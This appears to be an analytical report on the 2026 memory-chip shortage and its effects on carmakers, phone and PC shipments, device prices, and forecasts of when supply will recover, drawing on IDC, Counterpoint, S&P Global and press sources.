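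Customers other than cloud and AI companies receive 60–70% of the memory they order, according to TrendForce data cited by Yicai Global. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because buyers who expect partial deliveries tend to order more than they need.

Many cars also use DDR4 and LPDDR4, older types of memory that chipmakers are discontinuing. By January 2026, automotive LPDDR4 cost about 70% more than a year earlier, S&P Global reports. Chipmakers told S&P that they were discontinuing both types only for consumer products and would keep making them for cars for a few years. S&P expects them to do so until the end of 2027. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expect the supply to run out quickly from 2028, no matter how much carmakers offer to pay.

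Carmakers cannot easily switch to newer memory chips. A processor works only with the types of memory it was designed for, so moving from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 can require a new processor, a new circuit board and reworked software. The new parts must survive years of heat, cold and vibration, and Tom's Hardware reports that testing memory for use in cars takes months or years. When S&P made its forecast in December 2025, the ten most common cockpit designs planned for 2028 all used the older types, as did eight of the top ten driver-assistance designs. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S thought two years would be enough to redesign them if everyone started at once.

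Carmakers that had already switched to processors using LPDDR5 are less exposed to the shortage, even when their cars contain more memory. They still have to compete with data centres for memory.

### Price rises in China

On 28 April 2026 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced that it would raise the price of the lidar version of its God's Eye B driver-assistance option from 9,900 to 12,000 yuan on some models, starting 1 May. Gasgoo's *BYD Announces Price Increase for 'God's Eye' B Option* (2026) reports that the company blamed the worldwide rise in memory costs and let customers who paid a deposit by 30 April keep the old price.

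The increase of 2,100 yuan, or about $307, affects only buyers who choose the option. BYD left the list prices of its cars unchanged, according to *Automotive (2026)*. Caixin's *BYD Hikes Price of Driver-Assistance System as Memory Chip Costs Surge* (2026) reports that the system can steer through complicated city traffic, which takes higher-performance parts. BYD's explanation is plausible because driver assistance often uses 16 gigabytes of DRAM, and the price of that much DDR5 had risen by $314 by September, which is close to BYD's increase.

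Two days later Changan, another Chinese carmaker, added 3,000 yuan (about $440) to the lidar version of its Nevo Q07. Cars built before 7 May kept the old price. Gasgoo's *Soaring Chip Costs Force Another Automaker to Raise Prices* (2026) describes both increases as part of a wave involving more than 15 makers of electric and hybrid cars.

Despite these increases, the average price of such cars in China fell from 184,000 yuan in 2023 to 154,000 in October 2026, Yicai Global reports. Carmakers could charge more for an option, but they had trouble raising the price of the whole car because they were competing for fewer buyers.

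Bosch expects much larger cost increases in 2027. The table gives its estimates for the Chinese market, which cover DRAM, circuit boards and ceramic capacitors together. Yicai Global does not give a separate figure for memory.

| Car | Added cost per car |
|---|---|
| Petrol car with basic driver assistance | 2,000–3,000 yuan ($300–450) |
| Electric car with some advanced driver assistance | 4,000–8,000 yuan ($600–1,200) |
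| Car with a top Qualcomm cockpit chip and advanced driver assistance | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,500–3,000) |
| Highest specification for both | 20,000–25,000 yuan ($3,000–3,750) |

For the electric car in the second row, the increase would be 2.6–5.2% of the average price of 154,000 yuan, a far larger share than for either car in the worked example. The profit margin on building complete vehicles in China was 1.5% in the first half of 2026, or about 2,300 yuan on a car at that price. A carmaker with that margin would lose money if it absorbed even the lower estimate.

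Memory alone is unlikely to explain Bosch's highest estimates. If DRAM rose by about $20 per gigabyte, as DDR5 did, an increase of $3,000 to $3,750 would require 150 to 190 gigabytes, at least twice what most central computers have. Automotive memory prices may have risen more steeply than DDR5 prices, and circuit boards and capacitors account for some of the cost. Bosch also sells systems to carmakers, so it has an interest in persuading them to expect higher prices.

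Wu also said that higher DRAM prices alone had added about €2 billion to costs across the Bosch group. This is the largest sum that any supplier or carmaker named here has attributed specifically to memory.

### GM and Ford

In July, General Motors said it expected new vehicle prices to rise by 0.3% in 2026, after predicting that they would stay flat or fall slightly. That would add $150 to the price of a $50,000 vehicle. Tom's Hardware also reported that GM's costs would rise by $1.5–2 billion, mostly because of components, "especially DRAM".

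GM's later figures make memory's share of its rising costs less clear. In October the company expected the top of its earlier range, $2 billion, but EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026) reports that this total includes raw materials and logistics as well as DRAM. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, named steel, aluminium and logistics as the costs that had risen sharply over the previous two months, according to KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*. Memory therefore probably cost GM well under $2 billion. The company expected to pay more in tariffs, about $2.5 billion, and its adjusted operating profit still rose 22% in the third quarter.

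Ford faces a similar mix of rising costs. It raised its estimate of the year's increase in commodity costs to $2.5 billion, according to 金融界's *大宗商品成本逆风加码至 25 亿美元，福特汽车(F.US) Q3 核心利润仍逆势微升4%，上调全年指引下限* (2026). trend.at's *Ford übertrifft Gewinnerwartungen im Q3* (2026) lists chips among the causes, along with copper, steel and fuel, and says the Iran war had made freight more expensive. Ford still raised the lower end of its profit forecast by $500 million.

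### Predicted stoppages and feature cuts

In January 2026, analysts at the bank UBS warned that memory shortages could begin to disrupt car production in the second quarter, according to Cryptopolitan's *The rush to build AI data centers is squeezing supplies* (2026). By mid-July, chip suppliers had raised prices once or twice and were rationing deliveries more tightly, but car production had remained stable, according to supply-chain sources cited in Huang's *AI-driven chip price increases put automakers on alert as shortages stay limited* (2026).

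Honda stopped production at three Chinese factories at the start of 2026 because of a chip shortage, and extended the stoppage by two weeks in January. Reuters' *Honda extends China plants suspension on chip shortage* (2026) links the stoppage to late deliveries from Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple parts such as transistors and diodes rather than memory. Honda did not directly name the cause. GM's truck deliveries are expected to drop at the end of 2026 because the company is preparing its factories for new models, not because of the memory shortage.

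In June, American trade groups for carmakers, retailers, electronics companies and medical-device makers asked their government for help in a joint letter, warning that the shortage could raise prices sharply and damage supply chains, according to TechNews' *搶不到記憶體 美汽車、消費電子產業籲政府解決* (2026). Hyundai called on South Korea's chipmakers to strengthen the domestic supply chain. Neither the trade groups nor Hyundai reported a stoppage.

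Analysts also expected carmakers to remove features. In February, S&P Global Mobility (2026) told dealers to prepare for equipment that varied by version or even by the week a car was built. BYD and Changan instead kept the memory-intensive feature and charged more for it. S&P Global's May analysis suggests they did so because removing such features would save little money, buyers choose some cars for their large screens and AI assistants, European rules require many driver-assistance functions, and safety ratings reward others.

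S&P Global thinks carmakers are more likely to build fewer cheap cars if memory becomes scarcer, even though each uses little DRAM. If a company earns 3% on a $15,000 car and 10% on a $50,000 one, the small car brings in $450 of profit from $24 of DRAM, or about $19 per dollar of memory at 2025 prices. The premium car brings in $5,000 from $150 of DRAM, or about $33 per dollar. A company short of memory would therefore put it in the premium car.

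### The chip shortage of 2020–2023

The car industry's previous chip shortage began after carmakers cut their orders early in the pandemic and chip factories gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, carmakers were mostly short of microcontrollers, the small processors that run things like windows and airbags, and analog chips, which manage power and read sensors. Even a basic car needs many of these. In 2021 alone, the shortage kept the industry from building more than 10 million cars, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S.

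They expected the DRAM shortage to do less damage, with at most isolated stoppages in 2026 and 2027. They thought the most likely cause would be panic buying, since carmakers that rush to stockpile can leave everyone else short, as happened in 2021. A stockpile of memory is also less flexible, because a chip meant for one car system often does not fit another.

The industry has had more warning this time about which parts will become unavailable and when. S&P Global expects Chinese memory makers, led by CXMT, to provide some relief. CXMT has begun increasing its output of automotive DRAM, but will supply Chinese customers first. A carmaker outside China that has not redesigned its systems by 2028 could be left with otherwise finished cars that it cannot legally or practically sell because they lack a computer.

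## What the sales figures show, and how much is due to memory

In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped 255.3 million phones, about 72 million (22.0%) fewer than a year earlier. This was the steepest fall in phone shipments that IDC had recorded in any quarter. Makers shipped 62.7 million PCs, about 16 million (20.1%) fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026).

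### How research firms count phones and PCs

These figures count devices that makers sent to shops and distributors. Research firms cannot see every delivery, so they combine what makers report with information from suppliers and sellers, and estimate the rest. Apple, for example, stopped publishing iPhone unit sales years ago. Firms often revise their first results for a quarter.

The table compares four firms' third-quarter estimates. Omdia's come from Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* and Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3*. Counterpoint's come from *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) and *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (Kang, 2026). Gartner's come from *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026).

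| Firm | Phones | Change in a year | PCs | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 255.3 million | −22.0% | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Omdia | 254.7 million | −20% | 58.1 million | −21.2% |
| Counterpoint | – | −20% | – | −21% |
| Gartner | – | – | 55.4 million | −22.4% |

IDC and Omdia give almost the same figure for phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026. They report different declines from a year earlier because their 2025 figures differ. IDC's 22.0% decline implies that makers shipped about 327 million phones in the third quarter of 2025, and Omdia's 20% decline implies about 318 million.

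For PCs, IDC counts 7.3 million more machines than Gartner, probably because the firms include different kinds of computer, but their rates of decline differ by only 2.3 points. The rates are therefore fairly reliable, but subtracting one firm's total from the other's would be meaningless.

In April, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) predicted that phone sales would fall by 6% in 2026, less than half the 12.9% fall in shipments that IDC had forecast in February. Shipments can fall more than sales when shops run down their stock. Suppose a shop bought and sold 100 phones a quarter in 2025. If it sells 85 a year later and lets its stock shrink by five, it orders only 80. Its sales have fallen by 15%, but shipments to it have fallen by 20%.

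Omdia found shops and distributors doing something like this in the third quarter. They were cautious about restocking before the holidays because more expensive phones tied up more of their money. But this cannot explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. For that, stocks would have had to shrink by nearly 90 million phones in a year, most of a month's sales. TechInsights probably also expected the shortage to do less damage than IDC did.

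### IDC's forecasts from November 2025 to December 2026

IDC has forecast phone shipments for 2026 five times since the shortage began. The table also gives its forecasts for 2027 and for the average price and total revenue in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Shipments, 2026 | Shipments, 2027 | Phones in 2027 per 100 in 2025 | Average price, 2026 | Revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – | – | – | – |
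| February 2026 | −12.9% | +2% | 89 | $523 | −0.5% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | 85 | $550 | +3.8% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% | 81 | $581 | +6.3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | 75 | $586 | about +11% |

The fourth column, the August figure for 2027 and the December figure for revenue are calculations. In December, IDC lowered its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones to 953 million, so its August forecast must have been about 1,025 million.

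The largest change came between November and February, when IDC cut its 2026 forecast by 12 points. Even its early pessimistic scenario had been a fall of no more than 5%, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*.

In December IDC raised its forecast for 2026 phone shipments by about 34 million. In August it had expected shipments to fall by 27.2% in the second half of the year, but they fell by less than that in the third quarter. If shipments were about equal in the last two quarters of 2025, they would have had to fall by 32% in the fourth quarter of 2026 to match the August forecast.

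Makers may have shipped some of those 34 million phones early, instead of in 2027. In October IDC reported that some makers had raised their production plans because they expected parts to become scarcer, and warned that unsold phones could pile up if demand stayed weak. But Baburajan K reports that TrendForce found in late November that Samsung was cutting production because it had too many unsold flagships, and that Xiaomi was cutting to protect its profits. Early production could therefore explain only part of the change.

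So far, the May forecast for 2026 looks almost exactly right, while the forecasts for 2027 have been much too optimistic. In February IDC expected growth in 2027, but by December it expected a second fall nearly as large as the first.

IDC also lowered its PC forecasts. In February, it expected shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026 and then level off. It now expects them to fall by 13.9% to 255 million in 2026 and by another 11.2% to 227 million in 2027, which TechSpot reports would be the fewest since 2005. Shipments in 2027 would then be about 77% of their 2025 level, compared with about 89% under the February forecasts.

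IDC expects both markets to grow again in 2028, phones by 3.1% and PCs by 4.0%. Phone shipments would still be 22% below their 2025 level, and PC shipments 20% below.

### Counterpoint's less pessimistic forecast for 2027

Counterpoint and IDC now agree about 2026 but disagree about what happens next. ケータイ Watch's *2026年はグローバル出荷台数14.3％減、28年から市場回復の見通し カウンターポイントの市場予測で* (2026) gives Counterpoint's August forecast for 2026 as a 14.3% fall in global shipments, and in November the firm expected a fall of 13.9%. Counterpoint expects shipments to fall by 6% in 2027 and then grow by 6%.

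GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026) converts these percentages into numbers of phones. For every 100 phones that makers shipped in 2025, Counterpoint expects them to ship about 86 in 2026, 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028. IDC's equivalent figure for 2027 is 75. The difference between the two 2027 forecasts is about 72 million phones when both are applied to IDC's total for 2025.

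IDC cut its own 2027 forecast by the same amount between August and December. In August it expected the same number of phones for 2027 as Counterpoint did in November, so IDC may simply have revised its view sooner. Counterpoint has also become more pessimistic. Its analyst Yang Wang said the firm had expected 2026 to be the low point, but memory had turned out scarcer than it thought, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

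Phone makers' own plans fit IDC's forecast better. In November the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, citing supply-chain sources, reported that vivo had lowered its target from 85 million phones in 2026 to 60 million in 2027, a cut of 29%. It also reported that Xiaomi had cut its target by 25% and that Apple and Samsung had lowered theirs, but Honor had not (Gangwar, 2026, *Apple, Samsung, and other phone makers lower 2027 sales targets*).

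Counterpoint expects Apple's shipments to fall by 4% in 2027 and Samsung's by 3%. If those two companies ship about 45% of all phones, as they did in the third quarter, the market would shrink by 6% if the other makers' combined shipments fell by only about 8%. The targeted cuts of 25% and 29% at two of the largest of those makers are hard to reconcile with that. But the targets were leaked, and a company can raise a cautious target later if it finds more memory.

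### How much of the higher average price is a price rise

IDC expects the average phone to sell for $682 in 2027, up 50% from $455 in 2025. The average also rises when cheap phones disappear, even if the price of every remaining model stays the same, so a typical phone won't necessarily cost 50% more.

IDC's forecasts make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Phones under $200 made up 42% of shipments in 2025, and IDC expects them to make up 19% in 2027. Suppose that these phones cost $130 on average. For the whole market to average $455, all other phones must have averaged $692 in 2025. If neither group's average changes, the new mix gives:

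0.19 × $130 + 0.81 × $692 ≈ $585

The change in mix alone therefore raises the average by $130, or 57% of the $227 increase. The remaining $97 would be actual price rises.

IDC does not publish the average price of phones under $200, so the $130 is an assumption. The table shows the result for two other values.

| Average price of phones under $200 | Average of all other phones in 2025 | Average in 2027 if prices don't change | Part of the increase due to mix |
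|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $713 | $597 | 63% |
| $130 | $692 | $585 | 57% |
| $160 | $670 | $573 | 52% |

The average price of phones under $200 in 2025 was probably close to $130. Makers shipped 533 million of them that year, of which 173 million cost less than $100. If those averaged $80 and the rest $150, the overall average would be $127. It would be $160 only if nearly all of the rest cost just under $200, and $100 only if they cost about $110.

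A larger problem is that the calculation treats a phone whose price has risen past $200 as a cheap phone that disappeared and an expensive one that replaced it. If phones that used to cost $180 account for all 39 million of the expected growth above $200, the share due to mix falls to 48%. If the prices of 100 million phones rose past $200, it falls to 34%.

Changes among the more expensive phones, by contrast, raise the average price, because $300 Android phones are losing market share to iPhones. Apple's folding phone adds to this. In August, IDC expected it to sell for more than $2,550 on average. If 10 million people buy one in 2027 instead of a $1,100 iPhone, that would raise the worldwide average by about $15 without any model becoming more expensive.

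It is therefore reasonable to estimate that changes in the mix of phones sold account for about half of the increase. The same phone would then cost roughly 17% more in 2027 than in 2025 if no phones cross the line, and 28% more if 100 million do. This is consistent with IDC, which expects the major brands to raise prices by 10–30%.

The memory shortage also caused much of the change in mix, since makers dropped cheap phones largely because they could no longer build them at a profit. Separating price from mix therefore shows how the price of a given phone changed, but not how much of the overall change was due to memory rather than other causes.

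Quarterly average phone prices are best compared with the same quarter a year earlier, because the fourth-quarter average is always high, when many people buy new iPhones. In 2025 it was about $518, compared with $455 for the whole year. IDC expects $736 for the fourth quarter of 2026, which is 42% more than a year earlier and also higher than its forecast average for the whole of 2027.

IDC expects average PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *Your next phone could be 30% pricier in 2027*). IDC's February forecasts for shipments and revenue had implied a rise of about 15% in 2026. Cheap laptops are disappearing too, so part of these increases must also come from a shift in sales toward more expensive models. But nobody can repeat the phone calculation for PCs, because shipment figures by price band are not available.

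### PCs that shops bought early

The PC market had weakened less than the 20.1% fall in third-quarter shipments suggests. Makers and shops had stocked up in the first half of 2026 to get ahead of price rises. Shipments did not fall in the first quarter, and fell by only 3.8% in the second. Shops then spent the third quarter selling the stock they had.

Adding two quarters together cancels out the effect of sales shifting from one to the other. IDC's figures imply shipments of about 69.0 million PCs in the second quarter of 2026 and 71.7 million a year earlier. IDC now counts 78.5 million for the third quarter of 2025, according to Silva in *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*.

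| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 71.7 million | 69.0 million | −3.8% |
| July–September | 78.5 million | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Both quarters | 150.2 million | 131.7 million | −12.3% |

The 12.3% figure is a better guide to the market and is close to the 13.9% that IDC expects for the whole year. It may still leave out some of the effect, because the stocking had begun before April.

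The fourth quarter will probably be worse than the third. For the year to match IDC's forecast of 255 million, the first and fourth quarters together must be about 23 million below the same two quarters of 2025. The first quarter did not fall, so the whole decline must come in the fourth. If the fourth quarter of 2025 was about as large as the third, that would be a drop of nearly 30%. Kang reports that Counterpoint expects a 27% drop.

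Omdia's *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026) also links the third-quarter fall to the end of early buying. People bought early to avoid price increases caused by the memory shortage, so early buying is not really a separate cause. It changed the timing of sales much more than their number.

### Windows 10, tariffs, war and the economy

Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many companies replaced old PCs before the deadline. That made the third quarter of 2025 unusually strong, so the drop a year later looked larger. If the deadline added 5 million PCs to that quarter, for example, the drop from a normal level would be 14.7% instead of 20.1%.

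Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that number. In February 2025, IDC (2025) expected the end of Windows 10 support to bring double-digit growth to Japan's PC market that year and slower growth the next. But according to Tech Newsday, IDC also expected people who had not yet replaced their Windows 10 computers to support sales in 2026. The end of support could therefore have raised sales in 2026 as well as reduced them. Phone sales fell by even more without such a deadline, so the end of support cannot be the main explanation for both declines.

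US tariffs make devices more expensive for American buyers, so they cannot explain why people in Kenya or Poland bought fewer phones. In May, IDC expected phone shipments in 2026 to fall by 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, about three times as much as in North America, and by even more in the Middle East and Africa. Tariffs may, however, have changed when American companies bought PCs.

The US–Iran war is harder to dismiss as a cause. It raised oil and transport prices everywhere, and in May IDC named it a second cause of the fall in phone shipments. It may also have directly reduced demand in the Middle East, where IDC's forecast is worst. IDC listed disrupted logistics as one reason for the weak third quarter in PCs.

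IDC's February forecasts help show how much the war matters. IDC compiled its PC forecast before the conflict escalated, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*, and released its phone forecast at the same time. It then expected phone shipments to fall by 12.9%, and it now expects a 14.0% fall. IDC had therefore made 12.0 of the 13.1 percentage points of cuts since November 2025 before the war could have played much part. The PC forecast has worsened by 2.6 points since February, which leaves more room for causes other than memory.

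This is only a rough test, because memory prices also rose more than IDC expected after February, which should have made the fall deeper even without a war. Strong demand for the iPhone 17 may have offset part of both effects. Popal and Jeronimo attributed the February cut to the worsening memory shortage, but their forecast is based on judgement rather than measurement.

Processors and ceramic capacitors have also become more expensive, as IDC noted in December. IDC reports supply constraints in the PC market but does not separate memory from processors, so the number of PCs that went unbuilt for lack of each is unknown. Memory's share is clearer for phones, where it accounts for almost all of the estimated increase in parts costs, both in low-end models and in the iPhone 18 Pro.

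A weaker economy would normally reduce both the number of devices sold and their prices. In 2026 the number of phones sold fell but prices rose, even after allowing for the change in the mix of models. IDC also raised its revenue forecast for the year with each update, from a fall of 0.5% in February to a rise of about 11% in December. This pattern is typical when products become more expensive to make or harder to get. Weak demand may have made the fall in shipments worse, but it cannot be the main cause.

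The economy could matter more in 2027. In October Jitesh Ubrani, who follows the PC market at IDC, said conditions were worsening and the outlook could get worse before it improved. Some shops were already worried about having too many PCs at prices few people wanted to pay.

### Separating memory from the other causes

In the third quarter, Samsung's phone shipments fell by 5%, Xiaomi's by 29% and OPPO's by 39%, according to Omdia figures reported by Semiconductor Today. All three companies sell cheap and mid-range Android phones in emerging markets, and Omdia credits Samsung's result partly to its Galaxy A phones, which compete directly with Xiaomi's and OPPO's. If higher freight costs, expensive processors and weak economies explained most of the fall in shipments, the three companies should have done about equally badly, because those problems affect every phone maker. Samsung's phone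 business, however, had a steadier supply of memory than its Chinese rivals.

The gap between Samsung's and OPPO's results doesn't measure how many sales OPPO lost because of the memory shortage. When a Xiaomi or OPPO phone was out of stock or had become too expensive, some customers bought a Samsung instead, which improved Samsung's result and worsened the others'. Samsung also raised prices because of the shortage, so its own 5% fall was partly due to memory.

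Counterpoint expects Huawei's shipments to grow by 12% in 2026, even though Huawei sells mainly in China, where the market is shrinking. Its customers live in the same economy as its rivals' customers, so their response to its lower prices suggests that many Chinese buyers still wanted a new phone but objected to what rivals were charging. Huawei also has a strong brand at home and its own processors, which Counterpoint names among its advantages.

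Sales differ just as much between price bands. Almost the entire fall in phone sales is in phones under $200, where memory makes up the largest share of the cost. But a weak economy would also reduce sales of these phones, because the people who buy them have the least money to spare when food or fuel becomes more expensive. The comparison between makers is better evidence of memory's effect because Samsung, Xiaomi and OPPO were competing for many of the same customers.

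The timing of the fall in phone shipments is also consistent with memory being a cause. According to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*, Omdia found that shipments fell by 6% in the second quarter and by 20% in the third. The larger fall came after makers had used up their cheaper stocks of memory and the higher costs had reached shops.

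The evidence suggests that the memory shortage caused most of the fall in phone shipments in 2026. It is probably also the largest cause of the fall in PC shipments, but the end of Windows 10 support and the shortage of processors make its share there much less certain.

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from makers being unable to build phones and how much from people not buying them. Singh's headline gives tight supply as the cause, while IDC emphasises buyers keeping their old phones because new ones cost too much. Both seem to have happened, since Counterpoint found unusually low stocks in some regions, but Samsung had too many flagships. Makers may have run short of cheap phones while expensive ones went unsold. The difference matters for a recovery, because more memory would quickly help a company that cannot build enough phones, but would help one with unsold stock only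 if prices also fell.

Better figures on sales to users would help to settle this, but few are available. During China's Double 11 shopping festival in November, phone sales to users fell by 22% from a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported by 凤凰网. That matches the worldwide fall in shipments in the third quarter, so shops running down their stock cannot be the whole explanation, though the figure covers only one country during one promotion.

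The research firms also don't publish how the price and sales of the same model changed in each country. With those figures, an economist could compare countries where a phone's price rose with countries where it didn't, and estimate how many buyers each increase drove away. Figures on second-hand sales would show how many of those buyers bought a used phone instead. Counterpoint expects more people to delay an upgrade or choose a refurbished phone than to pay more for a new one, but shipment figures exclude refurbished phones, so they don't distinguish people who bought one from people who bought no phone.

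## How long memory is expected to stay scarce

Forecasts from 2026 put the end of the memory shortage between 2028 and 2030. In its latest forecast, from 2 December, IDC expects supply to stay limited through 2027 and ease in the second half of 2028, Gangwar reports.

### How IDC's date moved

In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027. Two weeks later, Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected shortages well into 2027 and some easing of prices from 2028. In June, IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast no meaningful relief before the end of 2027, and in July Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) moved the date to early 2028. Each of these IDC forecasts, including December's, put the improvement about 16 to 22 months away.

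Some of this delay is only a change of wording, because prices can stabilise long before they fall. On the same day in February, IDC forecast in *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) that the shortage itself would last well into 2027. A fairer comparison is between March, when IDC expected prices to start easing in 2028, and December, when it expected relief in the second half of that year. Over those nine months, the expected date slipped by about six months.

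Memory prices are still rising, though more slowly. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DRAM prices rose by 47% and flash prices by 63% in the second quarter of 2026, and that IDC expects a rise of 20–30% in the fourth. TrendForce forecasts a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10–15%, but its forecast covers only contract prices for conventional DRAM.

IDC expects device prices to peak in the second quarter of 2028 and PC prices to fall by only a few percent in the second half of that year, according to Brecher's *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*. PCs already cost 34.8% more on average in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A 5% cut from that level would undo about a fifth of the increase, and IDC expects another large rise before prices fall. IDC also expects no attractive laptop deals at the end of 2027, because makers will have used up the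 memory and drives they bought more cheaply.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected end | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of SK Group | March 2026 | 2030 | Memory, through SK hynix |
| Kearney | May 2026 | 2030 at the earliest | Consulting |
| Samsung | August 2026 | Possibly 2028 | Memory, phones and PCs |
| IDC | December 2026 | Relief in the second half of 2028 | Market research |

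Samsung and SK hynix benefit if customers expect a long shortage. A customer that expects to struggle to get memory until 2030 is more willing to sign a five-year contract at a high price. Amir (2026) points out in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* that Samsung gave its warning while its profits were rising. But the two companies know their own factories and order books better than anyone else, and they can partly make their forecasts come true by deciding how much to build.

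Kearney's forecast comes from a part of the consultancy that helps companies redesign products. A client that expects four more years of scarcity has more reason to pay for a redesign that reduces how much memory its product needs.

IDC sells data to both chipmakers and device makers, so it has less to gain from predicting any particular end date for the shortage. It called the last quarter of 2026 "perhaps the last best chance" to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price, a message that suits PC makers with unsold stock. So far, though, IDC's forecasts have mostly been too optimistic about the shortage.

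Contracts are better evidence than any of these statements because buyers risk their own money on them. Samsung's customers have signed five-year agreements for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM in case memory is still hard to get around 2030.

### Why the answer could be 2028 or 2030

In March, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, estimated that wafer supply was about 20% below demand. If customers want 100 units of memory and factories make 80, output has to grow by 25% to meet today's demand, and demand is still growing. The table shows how fast supply would have to grow each year from 2026 to catch up.

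| Yearly growth in demand | Supply growth needed to catch up by 2028 | Supply growth needed to catch up by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 16% |
| 15% | 29% | 22% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |

IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026, and Counterpoint later estimated about 24%. If supply kept growing at 24% a year, the shortage would end by 2028 if demand grew 10% a year, but would last until almost 2030 if demand grew 17%. A modest disagreement about AI spending could therefore by itself explain the two-year gap between the forecasts.

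The calculation equates a shortage of wafers with a shortage of gigabytes, but factories get more memory from each wafer as chips become denser. It also leaves out prices. High prices reduce demand, as they already have for cheap phones, so supply and demand can balance while many former buyers still cannot afford a device.

### New factories and who gets their output

The table lists the main factories that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were planning or building, with the start dates the companies had given by early 2026.

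| Factory | Product | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho (first) | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| SK hynix, Yongin, South Korea (first) | DRAM, including HBM | 2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan (existing building) | DRAM | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea (P5) | DRAM, including HBM | 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | Flash | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho (second) | DRAM | End of 2028 |
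| Micron, New York (first) | DRAM | 2030 |

Chipmakers rarely publish how many wafers each factory will process, so the combined output of these plants is hard to estimate. The plants will also reach full production well after their start dates, because chipmakers install machines in stages, a wafer takes about three months to process, and large customers test chips from a new plant before accepting them. A plant that starts in mid-2027 will therefore have little effect on laptop prices before 2028. CBINEWS's *IDC* (2026) also forecasts that meaningful new capacity will be fully available only in 2027 and 2028.

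Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders already take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity, according to IDC. TechSpot attributes that entire half to AI customers, but IDC's wording could also include agreements with other buyers, such as phone makers.

How much new memory plants help device makers depends on how much of the added output chipmakers have already promised to other buyers. Suppose existing factories make 100 units, 50 of them already reserved, and new plants add 20. If none of the 20 is reserved, the supply for everyone else grows by 40%, from 50 to 70. If cloud companies reserve 15 of the 20, it grows by only 10%, from 50 to 55.

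IDC expects something closer to the second outcome. Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and CXMT will all expand in 2028, TechSpot reports, but much of the new capacity will go to AI and server customers first because they are more profitable. A chipmaker could still sell more to phone makers, since ordinary DRAM now brings in at least as much revenue per wafer as HBM. But servers use ordinary DRAM too, and their owners can usually pay more.

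### CXMT and YMTC

The two large Chinese memory makers are CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes flash. CXMT is growing much faster than the rest of the industry. According to Counterpoint, total DRAM revenue was 4.7 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and CXMT's share rose from 5% to 9%, so CXMT's revenue was about 8.4 times as high. It shipped roughly twice as much memory as a year earlier if its prices rose fourfold, like the industry average, or about 50% more if they rose 5.5-fold, like the contract price of DDR5. Either increase would be far above the 16–24% growth expected for the whole industry.

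In February IDC did not expect smaller Chinese suppliers to offset the shortage meaningfully, and that still looks right for the world as a whole. If CXMT makes about 9% of the world's DRAM, another 50% increase in its output would add less than 5% to total supply. But servers take more than half of all memory by revenue, so if the whole increase went into consumer devices, device makers would have about 10% more memory. That would help the Chinese brands that get it, though CXMT also supplies Chinese cloud companies.

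Quality is no longer the main obstacle to using CXMT's chips in ordinary devices. In November 2025 the company presented DDR5 and LPDDR5X chips with top speeds close to its Korean rivals', though speed does not show how many working chips it gets from each wafer. YMTC's flash memory is also competitive. The company makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, and Samsung reportedly licensed its patents for that method in 2025.

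American export controls limit how fast both companies can grow. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories that make DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash with at least 128 layers. Two months later it put YMTC on a list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Both companies have gone beyond those thresholds, partly with machines they already owned, but they need many more to expand. In 2025 Samsung and SK hynix also stopped selling their used equipment to Chinese buyers because they feared a reaction from the US government.

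Most of CXMT's known buyers are Chinese. The company named Lenovo, Xiaomi, Transsion, Honor, OPPO and vivo among its customers in the prospectus for its share sale, published at the end of 2025. Transsion matters most for the cheapest phones, because it depends on selling them and has struggled to get older memory elsewhere.

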